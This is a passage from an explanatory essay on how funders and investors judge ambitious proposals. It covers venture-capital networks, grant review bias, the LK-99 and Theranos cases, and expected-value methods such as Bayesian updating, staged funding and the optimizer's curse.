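Average percentiles also hide the rare successes that golden tickets are supposed to find. A paper with 10,000 citations may rank only slightly above one with 1,000. Wang's 10% rule selected almost 700 papers, and one revolutionary paper among them would have raised the average by only about a tenth of a point. The test is good evidence that a lone reviewer's enthusiasm doesn't improve typical results, but weak evidence about the most extreme ones.

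### Startups that everyone wants

Investors who doubt a startup can still buy shares at a lower price, but a grant panel that doubts a proposal usually rejects it. The price of a startup's first funding round is therefore a rough measure of how many investors want it, and later valuations show whether the popular startups did better.

In *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, Walker (2026) used Carta's data to divide 5,700 startups that raised seed money between 2016 and 2020 into four equal groups by their valuation at the time.

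| Seed valuation | Became worth $1 billion | Reached 50 times the seed valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.8% | about 6% |
| Second quarter | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Third quarter | 2.6% | about 6% |
| Highest quarter | 5.6% | about 6% |

The expensive startups were no more likely than the cheapest ones to grow fiftyfold, but they were seven times as likely to become unicorns because they started closer to the $1 billion threshold. A company valued at $20 million needs to grow 50-fold to reach it, while one valued at $5 million needs to grow 200-fold. The growth figures use peak valuations and ignore dilution from new shares, so investors' actual multiples were lower.

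The best choice may depend on the fund's size. A very large fund needs companies that become huge, and Carta's *Can Small VC Funds Lead Competitive Seed Rounds Today* calls the biggest seed rounds a more predictable way to find them. A small fund can do well with a cheap company that grows to $250 million.

AngelList's records of first rounds show a similar pattern. The most expensive tenth of these investments were about six percentage points more likely than the others to rise in price by at least 10% at some point. But when Othman ranked the ten price groups by how often they returned 10x or more, the most expensive came fifth and the cheapest came sixth. Othman attributes this to founders with good credentials or early sales charging investors for most of that advantage.

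Price doesn't fully reflect demand, though, because a founder may turn investors away instead of raising the price. Othman explains the high returns on fund managers' unusually small seed investments this way. Those returns averaged 1.17 times the returns on the managers' typical seed investments. If that's right, startups that many people want to invest in would be better investments, but only for investors who can get in.

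The managers presumably made unusually large investments when they were most confident or faced the least competition, but these did only 1% better than their typical ones. Othman also tested whether individual managers were good at deciding how much to invest, by comparing their results with 1,000 simulations that randomly reassigned the same amounts among their companies. Of 56 managers with enough deals both before and after 2020, only three ranked above the 60th percentile in both periods. If many managers could recognise good startups that others had overlooked, more of them should have consistently gained from investing extra in their favourites.

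## How do networks of investors and scientists select and correct ambitious ideas?

Venture firms with many partners do slightly better than others. This seems to be more because early luck brings them better offers than because they choose better. In science, reviewers who know an applicant's work judge it more accurately but also favour it. Mistaken ideas seem to last longest when outsiders can't test them.

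### What investors get from each other

A network can give an investor early news of a project, private knowledge of the people behind it, help for the company after the deal, and criticism of the investor's judgement.

News matters because investors choose from the companies they happen to see. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019). The average firm looked at 200 companies a year and invested in four. Over 30% of deals came through professional contacts, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies the firm had already backed. Almost 30% came from the firm's own searches, and only 10% from founders who approached the firm. The chances for those founders may be even worse than the 10% suggests, because nobody knows how many wrote in and got no answer.

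The group of investors choosing is also small. In 2010, 462 active American venture firms gave 1,001 companies their first venture funding. Kerr and colleagues point out that a good idea can therefore go untested because its founders lack connections to investors, long before it competes for customers.

Most of the venture capitalists surveyed said they also help companies after investing, for example with strategy (87%) or by introducing customers (69%). Investors have an obvious reason to say this, but *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, provides stronger evidence. It examined new airline routes that shortened the trip between investors and companies they already owned shares in. After a route opened, the companies became more innovative and more likely to go public or find a buyer. The investors had chosen these companies before the route existed,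 so better selection can't explain the improvement.

### Well-connected venture firms

Venture firms often invest in a startup together, as a syndicate. Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2004), in *Who You Know Matters*, used these shared investments to map the American venture industry. They counted two firms as linked if both had invested in the same company within the previous five years, then measured each firm's centrality, or how well connected it was, in several ways. One measure counts a firm's links, and another gives more weight to links to well-connected firms. In the five years to 1999, New Enterprise Associates was linked to 369 other firms, while 186 of the 1,812 active firms had no links.

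In the 3,469 funds the researchers followed, an average of 34.2% of a fund's companies went public or were bought. A firm whose centrality was one standard deviation higher had an exit rate about two percentage points higher. That is roughly one more successful exit for every three funds of 18 companies each. In California alone, the difference was about five points. Companies were also more likely to get past their first funding round if their lead investor was well connected (72.4% instead of 66.8%).

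These exits are a rough measure of profit because a sale counts as a success at any price. Hochberg and colleagues estimated that the two extra points corresponded to about two percentage points more in annual returns for investors, based on the few funds that had been forced to disclose their returns.

The researchers measured each firm's network before its fund started investing, so the fund's success can't have created the network. They also adjusted for the firm's experience and past results. But talented partners might still attract both co-investors and good companies.

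The advantage also depends on the period. Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack (2017), in *The Stability of Centrality-Based Competitive Advantage*, reproduced the original result but found that central firms did better only during booms. Connections may be worth most when money is plentiful and many investors compete for the same few startups.

### Skill or early luck?

Venture firms that have done well tend to keep doing well, which is rare among managers who buy publicly traded shares. The usual explanation is skill, but a firm's run of success could begin with luck. Suppose every investment by every firm has a 20% chance of going public. After ten investments each, about 12 firms in 100 will have had four or more go public, and about 11 will have had none. Founders and other investors can't easily tell the lucky firms from skilled ones, and may offer the lucky ones better deals from then on.

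Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, used American venture investments made between 1961 and 2008 to test whether a firm's early successes predict later ones. For each additional company among a firm's first ten that went public, the share of its later companies that went public was about 1.5 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 8%. At that rate, the share would be six points higher for a firm that started with four successes than for one that started with none.

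About half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. The rest faded with time and was gone by about a firm's 60th company, which a typical firm reaches in its third or fourth fund.

To separate skill from circumstances, Nanda and colleagues replaced each firm's early record with that of other firms that had made the same kinds of investment at the same time. The other firms' early results predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own did. The successful firms had therefore mostly been in the right industry and place at the right time, because if they had been better at choosing or advising companies, they would have beaten the other firms, whose results would then have been a poor predictor of theirs.

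When firms moved into kinds of investment they hadn't tried before, the early winners chose no better than anyone else, which suggests they had no special talent for spotting such places.

The deals they took part in did change. After early success, firms invested larger amounts, joined larger syndicates and became more central in the network. They also made fewer investments in a company's first funding round, when its prospects are hardest to judge. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained after the comparison by year, state, industry and stage. This fits earlier research cited in the paper showing that founders will accept a lower price from a prestigious investor.

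The study records whether a company went public or was acquired, but not how much the investor made. This matters a great deal for long shots, because a firm that was unusually good at finding 100x companies, or at abandoning weak ones early, could look ordinary in these data.

If access to deals explains most of the well-connected firms' advantage, it does little to raise the average return on venture investments. A startup that many firms want will get funded anyway, so a firm that gets into the deal just takes another firm's place. Pension funds still have a reason to prefer well-connected firms, but the average return would rise only if firms chose startups better or gave them useful help, such as the visits that followed new airline routes.

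### The cost of investing with friends

Investors also choose partners who resemble them. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) used the biographies of 3,510 venture capitalists who had invested in 11,895 companies. Two investors were 20.5% more likely to work together if they had attended the same university, and 22.8% more likely if they belonged to the same ethnic minority. Companies backed by investors who shared these traits were less likely to succeed.

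| What the two investors shared | Relative change in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| A previous employer | −18% |
| An undergraduate college | −22% |
| Membership of the same ethnic minority | −25% |

Pairs with degrees from top universities did better than others, so similarity itself isn't the problem. Similar investors chose somewhat weaker companies, but the researchers attribute most of the harm to poor decisions after the investment. In the published version, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) add that the harm was greatest in early-stage deals.

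A likely reason is that friends are poor critics of each other. Suppose each of two investors has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a company's plan. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one sees it is 84%. If they think so alike that they always notice the same flaws, the chance stays at 60%. Friends may also see a flaw and not want to mention it.

Repeated partnerships seem to have a similar drawback. Du and Hellmann, in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, studied the top 50 American venture firms and found that deeper relationships between two firms led to worse exits. This is compatible with the finding that central firms do better, because a firm can have many partners without being very close to any of them.

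Startups appear to do better when their founders and investors share a background. Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing*, found that in a third of American venture deals, a founder and an investor had attended the same university. These startups were 2.6 percentage points more likely to go public than others in the same investor's portfolio, a large difference when only 6% of startups in the sample did so. They did no worse if the partner with the university tie left the venture firm after the deal, which suggests that the tie helped the investor choose the company rather than run it. *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Partnerships?* also found better results when investors and startup executives shared an ethnic background.

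Investors may therefore benefit from knowing the founder but do worse when they know their co-investors too well. Former classmates can tell an investor whether a founder is honest and persistent, which a slide deck can't show. A co-investor is more useful for a second opinion, which is probably less independent when it comes from a classmate. But none of these studies tests this explanation directly, and the two on university ties cover different periods and use different databases.

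Founders from universities that favour the children of alumni in admissions were more than twice as likely to have a deal with an investor from their own university. Because of these alumni ties, an equally good founder from elsewhere may never get to meet the investor, and this harm doesn't appear in investors' returns.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Grant reviewers face the same choice between knowledge and independence. The economist Danielle Li studied this choice in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using about 100,000 NIH grant applications. Li considered a reviewer connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

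NIH's committees have permanent members, who serve for several years, and temporary members, who come for a meeting or so. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members have more influence. Li could therefore compare applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should be about equally good, so any difference in their chances reflects the permanent members' influence rather than the applicants' merit.

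Li judged the quality of rejected applications by the papers that the applicants soon published on the same subject. This works at NIH because applicants usually need substantial early results to apply, and they often publish these results whether or not they win the grant.

NIH applicants connected to more of a review committee's permanent members had a slightly better chance of funding than equally good applicants without those connections, so the reviewers were biased. But committees with connected members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, and this gain in accuracy slightly outweighed the bias. Li estimated that ignoring what connected reviewers know would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by roughly 2% to 3%.

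This seems to contradict the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which the experts closest to a proposal's topic gave it the lowest scores. But those reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals, whereas NIH's reviewers knew the names and argued for their favourites in a meeting. Experts may judge ideas close to their own harshly but still favour colleagues they respect. If so, hiding the names in a first round of review would keep much of the expertise and remove some of the favouritism, but it would also hide applicants' track records, which are useful.

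Li's study applies less well to unusual proposals, because a scientist from outside a field is less likely to have been cited by anyone on the committee. That scientist is therefore less likely to have an advocate or a well-informed judge there.

### When a star scientist dies

A leading scientist can shape a whole field without reviewing anyone's grant. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing them with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

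After a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within a few years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Many of the newcomers came from other fields and built on different earlier research. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of these stars were in a position to block their rivals when they died, for example as journal editors or members of NIH committees. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure or thought the star had already answered the best questions. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's collaborators still held such positions, or if the people in the field were close-knit.

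The study suggests that some good ideas already existed outside these fields and that nobody was bringing them in. No change to how review panels vote would have helped those ideas, because they never reached a panel. The study doesn't show that a field is better off without its best scientist, who presumably did valuable work.

### Can scientists share results too quickly?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group of scientists can be more likely to settle on the wrong answer if they tell each other everything as soon as possible. In his model, scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse.

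1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
2. Each one uses whichever method they currently think is better and records the results.
3. They share their results with the scientists they are linked to.
4. Everyone updates their beliefs using all the results they have seen, and the process returns to step 2.

The process ends when everyone is almost certain that the new method is better or when nobody uses it any more. The second outcome is permanent, because results from the old method provide no evidence about the new one.

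A small example shows how sharing can do harm. Suppose that the old method cures 50% of patients, and that the new one cures either 55% or 45%. If the new method cures k of n patients, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is the better one by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(2k − n).

If a scientist who is 65% sure of the new method (odds of 1.86 to 1) tries it on ten patients and cures three, the exponent is −4. Her odds fall to 0.83 to 1 and her belief to 45%, so she goes back to the old method. With four cures, she would still be 55% sure and would carry on. If the new method is better, she has about a 10% chance of giving up on it after this first round.

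Suppose there are two such scientists. If they work separately, the chance that both give up is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they pool their results, they both give up when the new method cures eight or fewer of their 20 patients, and the chance of that is 13%. Pooling gives them better evidence than either would have alone, but one run of bad luck can stop both. When they work separately, one usually continues and can correct the other later.

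In Zollman's simulations, groups of scientists who all shared results with one another agreed fastest but were wrong most often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two neighbours, took longer to agree but were right more often.

Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If fewer researchers had heard about the 1954 result, more might have kept looking for bacteria.

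In a 2017 reply, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model with many different settings. They found that limited communication helped noticeably only in a narrow range of hard cases, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods. In easier cases, almost every group found the right answer, and the well-connected groups found it sooner.

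The two-scientist example behaves the same way. The table shows the chance that both scientists abandon the better method after the first round.

| Patients per scientist | Working separately | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |

With 1,000 patients each, sharing does negligible harm. The model is therefore a weak argument for keeping scientists apart, since nobody knows in advance whether a problem falls in the narrow range where sharing does harm, and slower agreement has its own drawbacks. But ambitious ideas may well fall in that range more often than others, because few people work on them and early experiments are small. A funder can get the benefit without restricting communication by paying a few groups to continue after the first disappointing results. In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubborn scientists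 protect a group much as sparse communication does, but that a group with both can take far too long to agree.

### LK-99: a mistake corrected in weeks

In July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers online about a material called LK-99. The team said that it carried electricity with no resistance, making it a superconductor, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. All known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so this would have been among the most valuable discoveries in physics.

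The papers included the recipe, which used common ingredients and took a few days in a furnace. Laboratories around the world began making the material at once, and many posted their results within days.

Some of the early news was misleading. One Chinese group posted a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet, another reported zero resistance at −163°C, and many readers took theoretical calculations from an American laboratory as support. This could have started a false consensus like the ones in Zollman's model. But the test was cheap, hundreds of people wanted to try it, and a real superconductor would have given a result that nobody could mistake for chance.

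Dan Garisto's Nature article *LK-99 isn't a superconductor* describes how researchers settled the question by mid-August. The samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose resistance drops sharply at about 104°C, almost exactly the temperature at which the Korean team had seen a drop. Ordinary magnetism explained the floating. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they hardly conducted electricity.

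Scientists corrected the claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor less than four weeks after the papers appeared. Before that, the idea had survived for over two decades in a small group. Two of the team say they first made the material in 1999, which is the source of the "99" in its name. The release may have been accidental, since one of the team reportedly posted the first paper without the others' permission.

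### Theranos: twelve years without a test

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and said its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The company raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of about $9 billion. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device and most of the rest on machines bought from other companies. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its device. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

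Theranos published almost nothing that other scientists could check, citing trade secrets. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable findings, complained about this in a medical journal in February 2015, eight months before Carreyrou's first article. Outsiders had no published instructions for building the machine, and the company controlled who could examine it.

Theranos's network lent the company credibility without testing its technology. The board included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and other retired officials and generals, hardly any of whom knew much about blood testing. The largest investors were mostly wealthy families and individuals, including Rupert Murdoch, rather than venture firms that specialised in medicine. According to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, one specialist firm, MedVenture Associates, met Holmes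 early on, asked technical questions that she couldn't answer, and didn't invest. There was no mechanism for passing that firm's doubts on to later investors, who saw only the famous people who had backed the company.

Carreyrou also describes how a consultant for Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests, asked to check the technology and was refused. Walgreens went ahead, partly because its executives feared losing the deal to a rival. Each backer could reasonably assume that another had looked more closely.

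Some people inside Theranos knew about its problems. Tyler Shultz, a young employee and George Shultz's grandson, raised problems with the company's quality checks in 2014, but his grandfather believed Holmes. The correction came when former employees spoke to a reporter and to regulators, who had no money or reputation invested in the company.

The comparison with LK-99 is not controlled. The Korean team seems to have made an honest mistake, while Holmes deceived people, and both cases are famous partly because they are extreme. Startups also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and most secretive startups aren't frauds. But the obstacles to correcting Theranos would have made an honest mistake hard to correct too. Only the company could run the test, its backers had little relevant expertise, and people who found problems had no easy way to tell the others. An investor can remove the first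 obstacle by insisting on an independent test before investing, and can count a refusal against the company, however eminent its other backers are.

### Findings that few people check

Few scientific results get as much attention as LK-99. Most depend for correction on whoever happens to work on the same question, and it matters whether those people are independent. Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019). They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They then compared the claims with a large set of automated experiments that had measured many such effects in the same way.

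Claims from a single paper agreed with the automated experiments 19% more often than expected by chance, while claims that appeared in several papers agreed 45.5% more often (confidence interval 21.8% to 74.2%). Claims repeated across papers therefore seem more reliable.

The researchers looked separately at 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims were more likely to hold up when separate teams had reached the same result in different ways, and less likely when they came from centralised communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods. Five papers from one circle of collaborators may all contain the same error, much as two investors with the same background may miss the same flaw.

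Some claims that failed the comparison with the automated experiments may still be true, because a drug can affect a gene in one type of cell and not in another. The study also can't prove that centralisation caused the difference, since close-knit groups might work on harder questions. Still, a funder considering an ambitious proposal can easily find out how many separate teams have reported the result it depends on, which is more informative than the number of papers.

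## How can one estimate the expected payoff of an unusual proposal?

The best starting point is the success rate of similar projects. A funder can adjust that rate for evidence about the proposal, multiply it by a realistic range of payoffs and subtract the cost. The resulting estimate will usually be too high for a proposal that stands out among many, so the funder should lower it. A cheap early test can make a bet worthwhile when paying for the whole project upfront would lose money.

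Suppose a university team has made a membrane that could lower the cost of turning seawater into drinking water, and asks a foundation for $10 million to develop it into a product. The foundation wants to know what the project would be worth to everyone, not only to the membrane's owners. It will count the project as a success if at least ten desalination plants are using the membrane by the end of 2036. The team, the membrane and the figures about them are invented, but the base rates are real.

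### Compare several base rates

No reference class matches the membrane exactly, so the foundation looks at three.

| Reference class | What counted as success | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early ARPA-E energy projects | Attracting private money | at most 18% |
| Venture financings in Correlation Ventures' data | Returning at least ten times the investment | 4% |
| Inventions in the Canadian programme | Making a profit | under 3% |

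The highest rate is at least six times the lowest, partly because the three classes define success differently. Private money gets a project only part of the way to a product, so 18% is probably too high for the membrane. Most of the Canadian inventors had less money and technical help than a university team, so 3% may be too low. The foundation starts at 4%, though another funder could reasonably start at 8%.

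### Adjust for the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the project will succeed, divided by its probability if the project will fail. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24.

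An independent laboratory has reproduced the team's main result. The foundation guesses that this would happen to 90% of projects that eventually succeed and 30% of those that fail, so the ratio is 3 and the odds improve to 1 to 8. But two membrane manufacturers have studied the results and declined to buy a licence. The foundation guesses that this would happen to 40% of projects that eventually succeed and 80% of those that fail, so the ratio is 0.5 and the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

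The starting estimate affects the result more than the evidence does here. With the same two ratios, a funder that started at 18% would end at 25%, and one that started at 3% would end at 4.4%.

Evidence is weak if a project that will fail would probably have it too. Almost any team can collect letters of support, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio for expert enthusiasm should often be only slightly higher. In the MIT mentoring data, a one-standard-deviation increase in mentors' interest multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.2.

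A funder can also easily count the same evidence twice. If it starts from the base rate for venture-backed companies, a venture firm's investment is not a reason to raise its estimate.

### Check the steps

The foundation can check its 6% by listing what has to go right. It gives the membrane a 40% chance of lasting long enough in seawater, a 40% chance of being cheap to manufacture, a 90% chance of approval for drinking water and a 40% chance of finding ten buyers. Multiplying these gives 5.8%.

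This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but their results may have a common cause. Suppose half of all membranes like this one use a sound material. Those have a 70% chance of passing each of the first two steps, and the rest have a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 40%, but the chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 25%, compared with 16% if the steps were independent, which raises the overall chance to 9%.

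Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. If the team must thicken the membrane to make it last, a durable membrane is less likely to be cheap, and the overall chance of success is below 5.8%.

The remedy is to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Drug approval rates work this way. In the example with two materials, a membrane that lasts has a 62.5% chance of being cheap, because lasting suggests that its material is sound.

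A long list of steps can make any project look hopeless. Ten steps with a 70% chance each give a 2.8% chance overall, which may be too low because a team that fails at one step may find a way around it. The estimate can also be too high if the list is short and leaves out a step where the project is likely to fail. The foundation trusts the base rates more than its guesses about each step, so it stays with 6%. If the steps had given 50% or 0.1%, it would have needed to look for a mistake.

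### Describe the payoff as a range

The foundation now estimates how much the membrane would be worth if it succeeds, in today's money and after subtracting later costs such as factories.

| Outcome if the project succeeds | Probability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few plants use the membrane | 60% | $50 million |
| Many new plants use it | 30% | $300 million |
| It becomes standard worldwide | 10% | $2 billion |
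| **Average** | | **$320 million** |

With a 6% chance of success, the expected payoff is $19.2 million. If the foundation had used only the most likely benefit, $50 million, it would have estimated the payoff at $3 million and rejected the proposal. Over 60% of the expected payoff comes from worldwide use, which has only a 0.6% chance of happening, so the $2 billion estimate for that outcome is the figure to check most carefully.

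The foundation also has to subtract the benefits that would have come without the grant. Another group is developing a similar membrane, and the foundation thinks there is a 40% chance that this group would deliver the same benefits just as soon. Only 60% of the expected payoff, or $11.5 million, is therefore due to the grant, which is $1.5 million more than the grant costs.

If another funder would have funded the same team, the grant would mainly free that funder's money for something else. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy advises caution about projects that seem to suit another funder, because a grant may speed them up only slightly, or the other funder may have rejected them for good reasons.

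Private investors would judge the membrane differently. If they received a tenth of the total benefit, they could expect only $1.9 million back from their $10 million investment, even without a rival.

### Pay for a test first

Staging means paying for a project in steps and stopping if an early test fails. Kerr and colleagues show how much value this can add, using the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. An investor who pays the full amount upfront loses $10 on average.

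Now suppose a test can identify the most promising tenth of such projects. Those that pass have a 10% chance of success, and the others have none. A project that passes has an expected payoff of $1,000, or $890 after the $110 cost. One project in ten passes, so the test is worth up to 0.10 × $890 = $89 per project tested, about 81% of the cost of the project itself.

This assumes that the test never rejects a project that would succeed. If it rejected half of those but still passed a tenth of all projects, the projects that passed would have only a 5% chance of success. The test would then be worth up to 0.10 × ($500 − $110) = $39. A test that passed projects at random would be worth nothing.

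The membrane team could spend the first $1 million on a year-long durability test in seawater. The foundation estimates a 40% chance that the membrane will pass, and would pay the other $9 million only if it does. Its expected cost falls from $10 million to $1 million + 0.40 × $9 million = $4.6 million. The expected payoff is still $11.5 million, because a membrane that falls apart in seawater would have failed anyway. The expected gain rises from $1.5 million to $6.9 million.

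Cheaper tests can make much more expensive projects worth funding. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) apply the same probabilities to a startup that would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. If the test costs $8.9 million, the project breaks even when the next stage costs $11 million. If the test costs $5.5 million, it breaks even when the next stage costs $45 million. They also describe evidence that after Amazon's cloud services made software startups cheaper to launch, investors in the sectors that benefited backed younger founders and fewer repeat founders.

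A test helps only if the funder acts on the result. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that investors may keep funding a failing project because it is somebody's pet project, or because they want a reputation for treating entrepreneurs well. A project can also pass its test during a slump and fail to get funding for the next stage.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the foundation estimates the payoffs of 30 proposals and the membrane ranks first. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, because a proposal is more likely to rank first if the foundation has overestimated it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

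*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example in which every project is worth zero and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three projects and about 2 with 30. Anyone who takes the highest estimate literally will, on average, overestimate that project's value by the same amount.

The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, reported that this still held after they fixed a mistake in their original simulation.

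Because of the curse, choosing the highest estimate also favours the projects that people know least about. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 article about choosing charities, simulates 15 well-studied programmes and 15 speculative ones. Both groups save the same number of lives on average and vary by the same amount, but the errors in the estimates are four times as large for the speculative programmes. The highest estimate was for a speculative programme 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who always chose the highest estimate.

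Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in large online experiments, where a company may use one experiment both to choose a change and to measure its effect. Measuring the chosen change again with new data removes this bias. A funder can do something similar by commissioning a new test of its favourite proposal, as long as it doesn't average the new result with the old one as if both were equally reliable.

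### Shrink the estimate toward the average

If new data aren't available, a funder can correct for the curse by moving each estimate toward the average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, while one with 100 five-star reviews scored 4.88.

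Smith and Winkler's formula does the same for estimates of value:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × average

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²).

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of the projects' true values, and σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. The weight α is close to 1 when the estimates are accurate and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. The formula assumes that the true values and the errors each follow a bell curve.

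In the charity simulation, the true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates for well-studied programmes have a standard deviation of 50 lives, so α is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. The errors for speculative programmes have a standard deviation of 200 lives, so α is 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. A speculative programme therefore needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a well-studied one. The donor did better with this correction than by always choosing a well-studied programme or always choosing a speculative one.

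To apply the formula to the membrane, the foundation starts with its estimate of $11.5 million in benefits from spending $10 million, or $1.15 per dollar. Suppose it believes that the proposals it receives are worth 50 cents per dollar on average, and that its errors vary about as much as the true values. Then α is 0.5, and the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × $1.15 + 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.83 per dollar, or $8.3 million.

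| Expected gain | Pay for everything at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $1.5 million | $6.9 million |
| Adjusted estimate | −$1.7 million | $3.7 million |

The foundation should reject the full grant but pay for the durability test.

The hardest part is estimating the two standard deviations, since nobody sees the true values. The formula corrects too much if several estimates rest on the same wrong assumption, which makes their errors move together, or if the funder has already made the same adjustment elsewhere. The foundation's 6% chance of success started from a base rate, so the correction should mostly cover its guesses about the benefits and the rival. That is why the foundation uses a weight of 0.5 rather than a much lower one.

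GiveWell doesn't apply the formula directly. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell mostly deals with the curse by adjusting the inputs sceptically, though not always consistently. For example, GiveWell multiplies the reported benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because most of the evidence for higher incomes comes from follow-ups to one experiment. *The best cause will disappoint you* doubts that this is enough, because after the adjustments GiveWell seems to treat two programmes as equally well supported even if one is still much more uncertain.

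### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some problems have no useful reference class. For example, practical fusion power might need twice as much research as it has had so far, or a thousand times as much. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method for such cases in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The method builds on a simple model of how likely success is at each level of spending.

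The model assumes that a problem is solved once total spending reaches some unknown amount. If people don't know even roughly what that amount is, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of spending as equally likely to reach it. If x is the lowest plausible amount and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z / x) / ln(y / x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a problem could take anything from $10 million to $10 billion, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, for a hundredth of the money. This is a reason to prefer problems that few people have worked on.

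Failure also changes the estimate. If the first $100 million doesn't solve the problem, the plausible range for the total cost narrows to between $100 million and $10 billion. Doubling total spending to $200 million then has a 15% chance of success.

To turn this into a value, Cotton-Barratt considers how much sooner an extra dollar would bring the solution. If a field spends $5 billion a year, an extra $5 billion brings the solution forward by about a year. Assuming that spending grows steadily, the benefit per extra dollar is roughly

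p × B / (R × ln(y / z)).

Here B is the benefit of having the solution for one year, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that B is $1,000 billion, R is $5 billion, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. These guesses give an expected benefit of $22 per dollar spent.

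The difficulty of the problem affects this answer less than one might expect. If the 50% chance required 10,000 times as much spending instead of 100 times, the benefit would only halve, from $22 to $11. But if p were 5% instead of 50%, the benefit would fall from $22 to $2.20, and any error in B would change the result by the same proportion.

The model fails when people know more about a problem than it assumes. For example, a problem may include a slow, predictable task that nobody can skip, so the first few doublings have no chance of solving it. The formula also assumes that other funders won't react, but an extra dollar may achieve nothing if it leads them to spend a dollar less. The formula estimates the value of an average dollar in the field, so it doesn't help a funder choose between two fusion startups. The $22 estimate is also rough and would need shrinking like any other, and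 Cotton-Barratt treats it as a reason to calculate more carefully.

### Hits-based giving

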